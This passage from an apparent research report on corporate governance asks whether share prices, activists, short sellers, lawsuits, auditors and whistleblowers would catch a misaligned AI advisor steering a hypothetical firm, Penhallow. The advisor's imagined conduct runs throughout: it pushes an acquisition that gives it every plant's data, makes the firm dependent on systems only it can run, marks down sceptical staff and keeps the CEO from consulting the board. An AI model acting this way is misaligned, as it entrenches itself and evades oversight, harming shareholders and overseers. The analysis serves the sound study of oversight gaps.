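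Investors recognized the value of satisfied employees when those employees eventually produced better results. The companies beat analysts' forecasts more often than their peers did, and their shares rose more when they reported earnings. The extra returns faded and were no longer statistically significant by the fifth year after a company joined the list.

Edmans could detect a 3.5% difference because he had about 100 companies and 26 years of data. By the formula above, detecting the same difference in a single company would take about 200 years. Good employers may also have had good managers, so the study doesn't prove that satisfaction caused the returns. Either way, investors took years to price in information that a popular magazine had published. Strategy B, in which Penhallow gradually loses its experienced and sceptical staff, damages the same kind of asset, and no magazine publishes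 a list of companies where this is happening. Investors might notice a loss sooner than a strength, but Edmans's results give no particular reason to expect that.

### General Electric's long decline

General Electric (GE) was once the most valuable company in the world, and hundreds of professional investors followed it closely. Jeffrey Immelt became its chief executive in September 2001, and in June 2017 the company announced that he would step down. Between those dates, GE's share price fell by about 30% while the S&P 500 index more than doubled. Ignoring dividends, GE lagged the index by roughly 7% a year.

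That record is very poor, but with a volatility of 25%, almost 16 years of it gives a t-statistic of only about 1.1, so luck could explain it. The gap also isn't a clean measure of Immelt's strategy, because GE's shares were expensive when he took over and the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged its lending business.

The worst falls came later, with GE's shares losing about three-quarters of their value over 2017 and 2018. In 2015 GE had paid about $10 billion for the power business of the French company Alstom, shortly before demand for gas turbines dropped. In January 2018 it revealed it would need to set aside $15 billion over seven years to cover old insurance policies. Later that year it wrote off about $22 billion of the value it had recorded for past acquisitions, mostly in its power division.

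Investors reacted fast to the facts they had, but they didn't have all of them. In 2020 GE paid a $200 million penalty to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. The commission found that about a quarter of the power division's profits in 2016 had come from lowering its earlier estimates of future costs, and that GE hadn't explained this to investors. GE neither admitted nor denied the findings.

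Nothing suggests that an AI system influenced GE's decisions, but the case shows that a public strategy at a heavily scrutinised company can go wrong for years before the share price fully reflects it. Penhallow is much smaller and would have far fewer people watching it.

### Would the price stop Penhallow's acquisition?

The market has the best chance of spotting the harm in Strategy A, because Penhallow has to announce the deal and its price, and investors can look up what similar software companies have sold for. If they conclude that Penhallow is overpaying by $400 million, its shares could fall by 5% within minutes.

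Investors may not conclude that the deal is harmful. The advisor helped write the case for it, so the announcement will probably stress the savings from better monitoring and leave out the weaker comparisons. If investors are enthusiastic about AI, as they often are, the shares might even rise. If the shares fall, the chief executive can tell herself that investors are worried about pump sales or are too short-sighted to understand the plan. She sincerely believes in it, and the advisor can supply as many arguments as she wants.

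A 5% fall would cost her $1 million on paper. It wouldn't attract a takeover, and Penhallow might not need to issue any shares. Unless an activist investor or a court intervenes, the deal could easily go through. The share price would then have reflected the problem without correcting it. The fall might discourage her from making a second such acquisition, but the first would already have sent the data from every plant through the advisor.

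The evidence from human mistakes should apply fairly well to the deal itself, but less well to what happens next. When a chief executive makes a bad acquisition, investors become more suspicious of her other plans, and the board may eventually replace her. If investors and the board don't know about the AI advisor, her successor may go on using it.

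## Can activists, short sellers and lawsuits force a change of strategy?

Managers can ignore a falling share price for a long time. Anyone who wants to stop them has to spend money, and usually expects to earn it back. Activist investors, short sellers and the lawyers who bring shareholder lawsuits do this for a living, so they are the outsiders most likely to act when a strategy looks bad.

### How an activist campaign works

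An activist usually starts by buying shares quietly. In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a company and hopes to influence it has five business days to disclose the stake. The activist often talks to the managers in private first. If they refuse to change course, it publishes a letter or long presentation on what they are doing wrong. Its last resort is a proxy contest, in which it nominates its own candidates for the board and asks the other shareholders to elect them. Many campaigns end before a vote because the company settles, giving the activist one or two board seats in return for a promise to stop campaigning for a while.

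The activist pays for all this itself, while every shareholder benefits. Penhallow is worth $8 billion, so a 5% stake costs $400 million. If an activist with that stake stopped Penhallow from wasting $400 million on the software company in strategy A, its share of the saving would be $20 million. Gantchev (2013), in *The Costs of Shareholder Activism*, estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy contest costs $10.7 million on average. The activist would need a slightly better than even chance of winning to cover that cost.

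The activist would also have to move fast, because Penhallow's shareholders would probably never vote on the deal. American stock exchanges generally require a vote by the buyer's shareholders only if the buyer issues new shares equal to at least 20% of those it already has. Even if Penhallow paid entirely in shares, the $1.2 billion price is only 15% of its value. The activist would therefore have to persuade the board in the few months before the deal closed. If that failed, it could try to win seats at the next annual meeting and press for a sale of the software company, but by then the advisor would have the software company's data.

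### What activists achieve

Activists often get at least some of what they want. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) covers more than 1,000 campaigns by hedge funds at American companies between 2001 and 2006. The funds fully or partly succeeded in about two-thirds of cases. The targets' shares had an abnormal return of about 7% in the weeks around the announcement and didn't lose this gain over the following year. The gains were largest when the fund wanted the company to sell itself or change its business strategy. Demands about governance alone had no clear effect on the share price.

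Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, studied about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007, following each for five years, and found lasting improvements in the targets' performance. This is evidence against the suspicion, held by many executives and lawyers, that activists were raising share prices at the expense of the companies' future.

But activists tend to pick companies that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. In *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value*, Cremers and colleagues found that targets improved less than similar companies that no activist had approached. In *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2019) found no extra improvement in operating performance after matching companies on their earlier trends. They found no evidence of harm either.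 The long-term share gains came from the smallest fifth of targets, whose average market value was $22 million. Penhallow is more than 300 times that size, so these results give its shareholders little reason to expect a campaign to make them richer.

The two-thirds success rate matters more for an outside check, though, than the long-term returns do, because it shows that activists can change what a company does. The bank Barclays counted a record 255 activist campaigns worldwide in 2025, which is still few compared with the tens of thousands of listed companies.

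This evidence should apply well to strategy A but poorly to strategy B, the move onto systems that only the advisor can run. An activist who examined Penhallow halfway through that move would see costs falling and profits rising, which is what activists usually ask for, and might even demand that the company move faster.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

An activist's demands carry more weight if the chief executive could lose her job. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model to explain why large American companies fire only about 2% of their chief executives each year. In the model, boards gradually learn how good their chief executive is. Taylor found that the average board behaved as if a dismissal would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He concluded that most of this figure reflected the directors' own reluctance rather than a real cost to the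 company, and that removing that reluctance would raise shareholder value by about 3%.

The official number of dismissals may be too low, since boards often let a failing chief executive retire or "pursue other opportunities". In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen estimated that between 38% and 55% of all departures wouldn't have happened if the company had performed well. If one chief executive in ten leaves in a typical year, about 4% or 5% of all chief executives leave because of poor performance, at least twice Taylor's figure. Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's ability.

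Either way, whether a board dismisses a chief executive depends mostly on results it can measure. Penhallow's chief executive could lose her job a few years after adopting strategy A if the software company disappointed, whereas strategy B would make her look like a success.

### How short sellers find and publish bad news

A short seller that publishes research first looks for a company whose shares seem far too expensive, often because its accounts look wrong. The research can include reading years of filings, visiting sites to check whether factories exist, and interviewing former employees. The short seller then sells borrowed shares and publishes a report. If it sells a million borrowed Penhallow shares at $40 and the report pushes the price down to $34, it makes $6 million, minus the borrowing fee and the cost of the research.

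Short sellers as a group are good at spotting fraud early. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied American companies that regulators later penalised for misrepresenting their finances. The number of shares sold short began to rise above the level expected for similar companies about 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more when the misconduct was worse. Heavier short selling also went with faster discovery, and it limited how far false information inflated the share price.

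Karpoff and Lou studied companies that had misstated their finances, but an AI-steered strategy may involve no false accounts. Short sellers also bet against companies that are merely overpriced, but a 5% overvaluation, as in strategy A, would rarely earn them enough to justify months of work and the risk of a lawsuit. In strategy B, they would probably lose money because they would be betting against a company with rising profits.

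### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard shows how long a company can survive even when its critics are right. In 2008 a German shareholder association accused it of misleading accounts. Prosecutors pursued people linked to the association, who had bet against the shares without disclosing it. The *Financial Times* began questioning the accounts in April 2015. In February 2016 short sellers published a report under the name Zatarra accusing Wirecard of money laundering, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated them for market manipulation.

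Before the Zatarra report, Wirecard's shares cost about €40. By September 2018 they cost more than €190, the company was worth about €24 billion, and it had joined the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares. A short seller who had sold at €40 and held on would have been losing more than €150 a share, despite being right about the company.

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, using documents from a whistleblower, that Wirecard staff in Singapore had apparently forged contracts. The shares fell sharply. On 18 February BaFin responded by banning new bets against the shares for two months, citing the risk to market confidence, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's auditor had approved its accounts for years, but refused to do so on 18 June 2020 because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. The shares lost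 more than 60% of their value that day, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

Five years passed between the newspaper's first articles and the collapse, or 12 if the count starts with the shareholder association. The critics could see the problem and had a reason to object, but they needed an auditor or a regulator to make Wirecard open its books. The regulator distrusted the critics because they stood to profit.

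Wirecard's executives had a great deal to hide and fought hard, so a company with sincere managers might give way sooner. But Wirecard's critics were trying to establish a fact, whether the money existed. Critics of an AI-steered strategy would usually have only a difference of opinion about what was good for the company.

### Fewer short sellers, and a conviction

Short sellers who publish their research are becoming rarer. According to Accounting Today's *Fraud verdict deals blow to short sellers' dwindling ranks*, the number of hedge funds that mainly bet on falling prices dropped by more than 70% between 2008 and 2024, and new public campaigns have declined sharply since their 2015 peak. Jim Chanos, famous for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, decided in 2023 to close his funds. Nate Anderson announced in January 2025 that he was disbanding Hindenburg Research,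 whose targets had included the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, and wrote about the personal toll of the work. Years of rising share prices caused much of the decline, and short selling also became riskier because large numbers of small investors bid up heavily shorted shares.

Prosecution is a newer risk for short sellers. On 1 June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, on 13 of 17 fraud counts. Prosecutors said he had made more than $20 million by publishing comments about companies and trading quickly on the reaction. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) describes one of their examples. In January 2019, Left bet against Roku, which makes streaming boxes, and then posted that the company was "uninvestible". He claimed to be only watching the stock, but he made $700,000 from his bet that day.

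The case concerned Left's statements about his own trading. As the law firm Fenwick points out, it did not depend on his research being false, and regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised. The judge scheduled sentencing for 31 August. The main count carries a maximum sentence of 25 years, and Left said he would appeal.

Other short sellers reacted by changing their disclaimers. Left had disclosed that he might close his positions after publishing, and prosecutors argued that he should have said he intended to. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that the short seller Muddy Waters had already revised its notice after Left's indictment in 2024. The firm used to tell readers that it would begin buying back most of its position on publication, and it added the words "possibly all". Some investors said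 they were waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to keep backing short-selling funds.

An honest disclaimer is easy to write, so the verdict needn't stop anyone from publishing accurate criticism. In November 2026 Hunterbrook Media's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026) disclosed that an affiliated fund was betting against the chipmaker AMD. The greater danger is that courts or regulators go on to require short sellers to hold their positions for some time after publishing. Wirecard's share price showed that holding a short position can ruin a seller whose criticism is correct.

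### What shareholders can sue over

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and we can assume Penhallow is too. Its directors have a duty of oversight, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. A shareholder who thinks they have failed can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The judge in *Caremark* warned that such claims were among the hardest in company law to win.

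Shareholder lawsuits sometimes succeed. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors, arguing that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. In 2021 a court let the case go ahead, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Courts are much less willing to punish bad business decisions. In 2009 the same court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because the duty of oversight doesn't make directors liable for misjudging business risk. An earlier case looks a lot like strategy A. The drug distributor McKesson bought a software company, HBO & Company, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent. In 2000 the court dismissed the claim that McKesson's directors had been careless, because they had relied on expert advisers who had also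 missed the fraud.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on a "person" with suitable expertise whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. It is unclear whether an AI system could count as one. Penhallow's directors may be protected even if it can't, because the chief executive presents the advisor's recommendations as her own and they are entitled to rely on her.

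A shareholder also needs evidence before suing. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, but the state narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally see only a set list of formal records, mainly minutes, papers that went to the board and financial statements. To get more, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. Before the change, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records didn't contain enough information.

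The list includes a memo that the advisor wrote for Penhallow's board, but not the chief executive's private conversations with the advisor. If a lawsuit survives the company's motion to dismiss, the shareholder can demand far more, including those conversations, but may need them to defeat the motion.

### AI chats as evidence

Courts have begun to treat conversations with AI systems much like other documents. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a financier accused of fraud couldn't withhold material he had produced with Anthropic's Claude while preparing his defence. Claude wasn't a lawyer, his lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and he had little reason to expect confidentiality under its terms. A chief executive who had asked an AI system about an acquisition would have an even weaker case for withholding the conversation.

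A Delaware case decided in March 2026 concerned strategy more closely. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought an American studio, Unknown Worlds, and owed its former owners up to $250 million more if the studio's games earned enough. Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT about ways to avoid the payment, and in July 2025 the company removed the studio's leaders. The Court of Chancery ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive. The court discussed the ChatGPT conversations as evidence of Krafton's intentions.

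In this case, an outside check took about eight months to reverse a decision that an AI system had helped to plan. ChatGPT was helping the chief executive do something he already wanted to do, so the case isn't an example of a misaligned advisor. The other side also had a written contract and up to $250 million at stake. Penhallow's shareholders have no contract that forbids a bad acquisition or the replacement of experienced staff.

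The chats might also reveal less at Penhallow than at Krafton, where they showed a motive. If Penhallow's advisor never states its aim, its chats with the chief executive would contain only ordinary-looking advice, and a judge who read them all might conclude that the chief executive had been diligent.

### Why private AI advice may weaken the board

Activists and courts work largely through the board, by changing who sits on it or making directors afraid to neglect their duties. Ferreira and Li give a reason to think AI advice could weaken boards just when shareholders need them.

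In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and has to judge whether it is good. If she can't, she can ask the board, and the deal then succeeds with probability 1 − *η*, where *η* reflects the harm from distracting the directors from their other work. But asking reveals that she couldn't judge the deal herself. Before AI, a chief executive who has failed to judge one deal has only a one-in-three chance of being able to judge the next, while a newcomer has an even chance, so a tough board will replace a chief executive who asks.

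Let *π* be the probability that the board is tough, *w* her bonus if the deal succeeds, and *B* the value she places on keeping her job. If she keeps quiet, she gets no bonus but stays in her job. So she asks for help only if

(1 − *η*)*w* + (1 − *π*)*B* ≥ *B*, or equivalently *π* ≤ (1 − *η*)*w*/*B*.

Shareholders who want the chief executive to be open with the board therefore can't make the board too tough. They accept that it will sometimes keep a chief executive it ought to replace.

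Now suppose she can ask an AI system, which solves a problem that has defeated her with probability *κ*. It is less reliable than the board, but nobody finds out that she asked. Her condition for going to the board becomes

*π* ≤ (1 − *η* − *κ*)*w*/*B*.

The limit on toughness falls, so the shareholders choose a friendlier board. In Ferreira and Li's example, *η* = 0.4, *κ* = 0.2, *B* = 0.048 and the effort of finding a deal has a cost of 0.02. Their formulas then give a best probability of toughness of 50% without AI and 28% with it. The best bonus also falls by a sixth, because a safer job makes up for lower pay. The chief executive is no better off, and the shareholders are worse off because they keep more bad chief executives.

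If the shareholders changed neither the bonus nor the board, she would be better off asking the AI, even though the board would succeed 60% of the time and the AI only 20%.

When AI mainly makes the chief executive more capable, the best board is still friendlier than before, but the company gains more from her better work than it loses from weaker monitoring. It helps that directors can use AI too, but to reverse the effect completely, AI would have to improve their abilities more than hers. Ferreira, writing for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, calls this unlikely, because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

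The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested its predictions on real boards. It also assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI does. If that stops being true, a chief executive who cares only about her bonus and job has no reason to consult the board. The AI in the model makes honest mistakes, but a misaligned advisor that wanted to avoid scrutiny, as Penhallow's does, could also encourage her not to involve the directors.

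Under the model, activism may make the chief executive more dependent on the advisor. Suppose an activist wins two seats at Penhallow after strategy A and fills them with directors eager to replace a failing chief executive. She now has more to lose by admitting uncertainty to the board, so she may turn to the advisor, which she can still consult in private. The new directors might well block the next big acquisition, which would need the board's approval. But much of strategy B consists of purchasing and hiring decisions that reach the board only if she raises them.

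## What do auditors, analysts and rating agencies examine, and who uncovers misconduct?

Penhallow's directors see only the parts of strategy B that the chief executive shows them. Auditors, analysts and rating agencies study the company from outside. Economists call them gatekeepers because investors rely on their approval before investing. Their jobs don't include judging whether the company's strategy is wise or whose interests it serves.

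### What an audit covers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its *AS 1000* standard requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor, and auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. If Penhallow earns $500 million before tax, that threshold is $25 million. The payment to the trade association in strategy C would be far smaller, and the auditor would not object to it as long as Penhallow recorded it correctly.

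Auditors see more than almost any other outsider. They can read contracts and board minutes, ask banks to confirm balances and check samples of invoices against deliveries. The company pays them, although US law has required a committee of independent directors to hire them and set their fees since the early 2000s. Their refusal to sign the accounts can lead to a company's collapse, as it did at Wirecard.

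Auditors must consider whether a company might soon go out of business, but under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events".

Auditors come closest to judging strategy A after the deal is done. Penhallow would record much of the $1.2 billion price as goodwill, the part of the price above the value of the software company's identifiable assets. Every year it would have to check whether the goodwill had lost value, and the auditor would test the forecasts behind that check. But American rules apply the check to a whole business unit. If Penhallow put the software company into a pump division worth $3 billion more than its value in the accounts, that surplus would more than cover the $400 million overpayment, and Penhallow would not have to write anything off.

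The auditor would look closely at strategy B too, because it moves the company's records onto new systems. Auditors of large American companies must give an opinion on the controls that keep financial reports accurate, so they would test whether the new systems recorded payments properly. If they did, the auditor could approve the systems even though Penhallow could no longer operate without the advisor.

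### Analysts, rating agencies and Enron

Analysts forecast a company's profits by reading its reports, questioning its managers and talking to its customers. Many work for banks and brokers that sell the research to investors but may also want business from the companies it covers. An analyst would have a view on the price in strategy A. In strategy B, the analyst would see costs falling and probably raise the profit forecast.

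Rating agencies often see a borrower's confidential forecasts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Lenders want to know whether Penhallow can repay them. Wasting $400 million would barely affect that, because the shareholders of an $8 billion company would absorb the loss first. If Penhallow borrowed the entire $1.2 billion, an agency might well lower its rating, but because of the added debt rather than the waste.

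Analysts and rating agencies can miss a disaster even when it is the kind they are supposed to detect. Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and inflate its profits. On 16 October 2001 it announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Its shares had already fallen from about $90 to about $33 in 14 months. On 31 October the average analyst recommendation was still 1.9 on a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (sell). The three main rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade, the category for borrowers they consider fairly safe, until 28 November, four days before it filed for bankruptcy.

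Both groups could blame Enron's false accounts, and the rating agencies said the company had misled them. The agencies also knew that a lower rating would let some lenders demand their money back, so a downgrade could itself cause a default. The analysts also had conflicts of interest. In 2003 ten large banks and brokers agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over biased research, and to separate their analysts from the bankers who advised companies.

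Penhallow's accounts would be accurate, so its analysts would have better information than Enron's did. But that information would mostly be about profits and debts.

### American audits in 2026

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved Enron's accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 in response to Enron and similar scandals.

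The PCAOB's inspectors count an audit as seriously deficient if the firm didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. They examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). Among the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports much higher rates for the next two firms, 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton.

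These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), an explainer from the profession's own association, only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement.

Some of the improvement may not be real. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, notes that Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in one year. He puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four had continued their recent trend, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Kramer suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),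 which oversees it, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. He admits that this is speculation because the process is confidential.

Results from other countries give his doubts a little support. In Jha's figures, the foreign members of the big accounting networks got slightly worse in 2025, with deficiencies rising from 24% to 26%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international group of audit regulators found problems in 35% of the audits its members inspected, up from 34%. But the foreign firms have different staff and clients, so the American firms may really have improved even though the foreign ones didn't.

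The PCAOB has also lost funding and independence. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9% to $362.1 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut, which the SEC still has to approve.

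The board also proposes to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments to identify risky clients. That could help inspectors find bad audits faster, but it would give the firms some influence over where inspectors look.

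Weaker inspections would hurt Penhallow's shareholders if its accounts were false, but even a flawless audit would change very little for the three strategies as described.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news reports on each remaining case to find out who first exposed the fraud. The company itself did so in 64 cases, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases break down as follows.

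| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

The figure for short sellers includes cases where an unusual rise in short selling suggested that they were behind the revelation. When the economists gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%. For Enron, the economists credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive who became famous as its whistleblower, supplied important details, but they gave credit to whoever had started the process that exposed the fraud.

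Employees rank high in this table partly because they come across evidence at work, whereas short sellers have to look for it. Financial rewards also encourage employees to report fraud. Under an American law against defrauding the government, people who report a fraud can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Many healthcare companies are paid with public money, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The whistleblowers who won such cases collected an average of $46.7 million.

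Most employees who speak up can expect no such reward. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

Auditors also risk losing a client if they expose its fraud. Half of those who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Many auditors may not have seen finding fraud as their main job. The head of one large firm described an audit as checking statements "based on information that the company itself provides". After a new standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of fraud cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The scandals of those years had probably made them more careful too, but the increase suggests that auditors find more fraud when they know they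 are expected to look for it.

Tips were even more important in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees provided 55% of the tips. Customers and suppliers provided most of the rest. External auditors were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds.

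That figure is much lower than the 10.5% in the table because the two studies cover different kinds of fraud. Most of the examiners' cases involved people stealing from their employers, including charities and government offices, and the median loss was $104,000. An audit of a large company is unlikely to find a theft that small.

Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. All these figures come from detected frauds. Undetected ones may well last longer, so 23 months is probably too short for executive fraud as a whole.

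### How much fraud stays hidden

In a later study, published in 2023, Dyck and his two co-authors used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds never come to light. The firm audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. When it collapsed after Enron, its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and short sellers were searching the same companies for the next Enron.

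This created a natural experiment, meaning an event that happens to treat two similar groups differently, much as a researcher might do on purpose. Let *F* mean that a company commits fraud and *C* that someone catches it. Then

Pr(*F* and *C*) = Pr(*C* | *F*) × Pr(*F*).

The left-hand side is the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught, which researchers can observe. Pr(*C* | *F*) is the detection likelihood, the chance that a company committing fraud gets caught. Pr(*F*) is the share of companies that commit fraud, caught or not.

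The economists made two assumptions. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been as likely as other companies to commit fraud before the collapse, so Pr(*F*) was the same for both groups. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which makes the detection likelihood for that group 1. Dividing the equation for the other companies by the equation for Andersen's clients then removes Pr(*F*) and leaves

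detection likelihood = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's clients caught.

If, for example, 2% of other companies were found to have committed fraud, compared with 6% of Andersen's former clients, the normal likelihood of detection would be one in three.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The likelihood of detection was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases the SEC pursued. The economists' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It combines the first two measures because new auditors were especially likely to find those problems.

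The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures, and their rates of detected fraud were similar from 2004 to 2006, once the suspicion had faded. The second assumption is almost certainly false, because even determined investigators miss some frauds. The estimate therefore overstates the likelihood of detection. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's clients, the normal detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26.

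In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. The economists divided this share by 0.33 to estimate that about 10% were committing fraud, whether or not it came to light, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

This figure is less certain than the detection likelihood, because it applies a rate based on accounting problems to a wider range of lawsuits. Using the study's 0.47 for securities fraud in general would give about 7%. The companies also usually settled these lawsuits without admitting anything, so some of the alleged frauds may have been mistakes.

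Even so, once a scandal made people look for evidence that already existed, they found perhaps three times as much fraud at Andersen's former clients as they normally would have.

### When the plan comes from an AI advisor

This evidence would apply quite well if an AI advisor led Penhallow to falsify its accounts, because someone would have to invent sales or hide debts, and an employee or auditor might notice. But none of the three strategies requires false figures. In the examiners' study, 89% of the frauds involved attempted concealment, such as forging or destroying documents, which can itself expose a fraud. Penhallow's invoices and contracts would all be real. The chance of anyone exposing its advisor is therefore probably lower than one in three, although nobody has measured it.

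Penhallow would also have few people who could tip anyone off. The examiners found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means. An AI advisor has no personal spending to arouse suspicion, and the chief executive may have nothing to confess because she believes in the plan.

A purchasing manager might realise during strategy B that Penhallow was losing the ability to work without the advisor, but she would have no obvious person to tell. American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report suspected crimes or breaches of regulations, and the rewards come out of the money the government recovers. She would get neither protection nor a reward for reporting a legal plan she considered unwise. She could still complain to a director or a journalist, but she may be one of the sceptical employees whom the advisor's hiring system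 has marked down.

An AI advisor is in some ways easier to investigate than a dishonest human. Two executives can plan a fraud in person and leave no record, whereas AI systems often store their conversations, as in the case of Krafton's chief executive. Investigators can also question a model hundreds of times, as Betley and colleagues did, which nobody can do with a human suspect. The model's supplier might notice a pattern across many clients that no single client could see, if its privacy terms allowed it to look. It would then have to be willing to publish an embarrassing finding.

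Outsiders would first need a reason to ask for those records, such as a scandal. If investigators caught an AI advisor steering one company, they would probably re-examine other companies that used it, as they did with Andersen's clients. A popular model could have far more clients than Andersen had, so one discovery might expose a great deal. But Andersen's clients were easy to identify because it signed an opinion in each one's annual report, while companies generally don't have to say which AI systems their executives consult.

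## Do investors reward companies for announcing AI?

Many companies voluntarily talk to investors about AI. Li (2025) found in *AI Washing* that the share of American companies mentioning AI on their quarterly calls with investors rose from almost zero in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024. If investors pay more for a company's shares when it promises to rely more heavily on AI, the prospect of a higher share price will encourage executives to rely on a misaligned advisor instead of discouraging them.

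### How an event study works

Researchers usually measure investors' response with an event study. They begin by estimating what a share would have returned without the announcement, using its record over the previous months:

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *β* is how strongly the share moves with the market, and *α* is its average return on days when the market return is zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

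Suppose Penhallow announces that an AI system will take over its purchasing. Its *α* is zero and its *β* is 1.2, so if the market rises by 1% that day, Penhallow's shares should rise by 1.2%. If they rise by 3.2%, the abnormal return is 2%, or $160 million for a company worth $8 billion. Researchers often add up abnormal returns over three days, because news can leak early or spread slowly.

One company's result means little because, with the 25% yearly volatility assumed earlier, Penhallow's shares would typically move about 2.8% over three days for other reasons. Averaging the results of 500 unrelated announcements reduces this noise to about 0.12%, so researchers can detect an average effect of a quarter of a percent.

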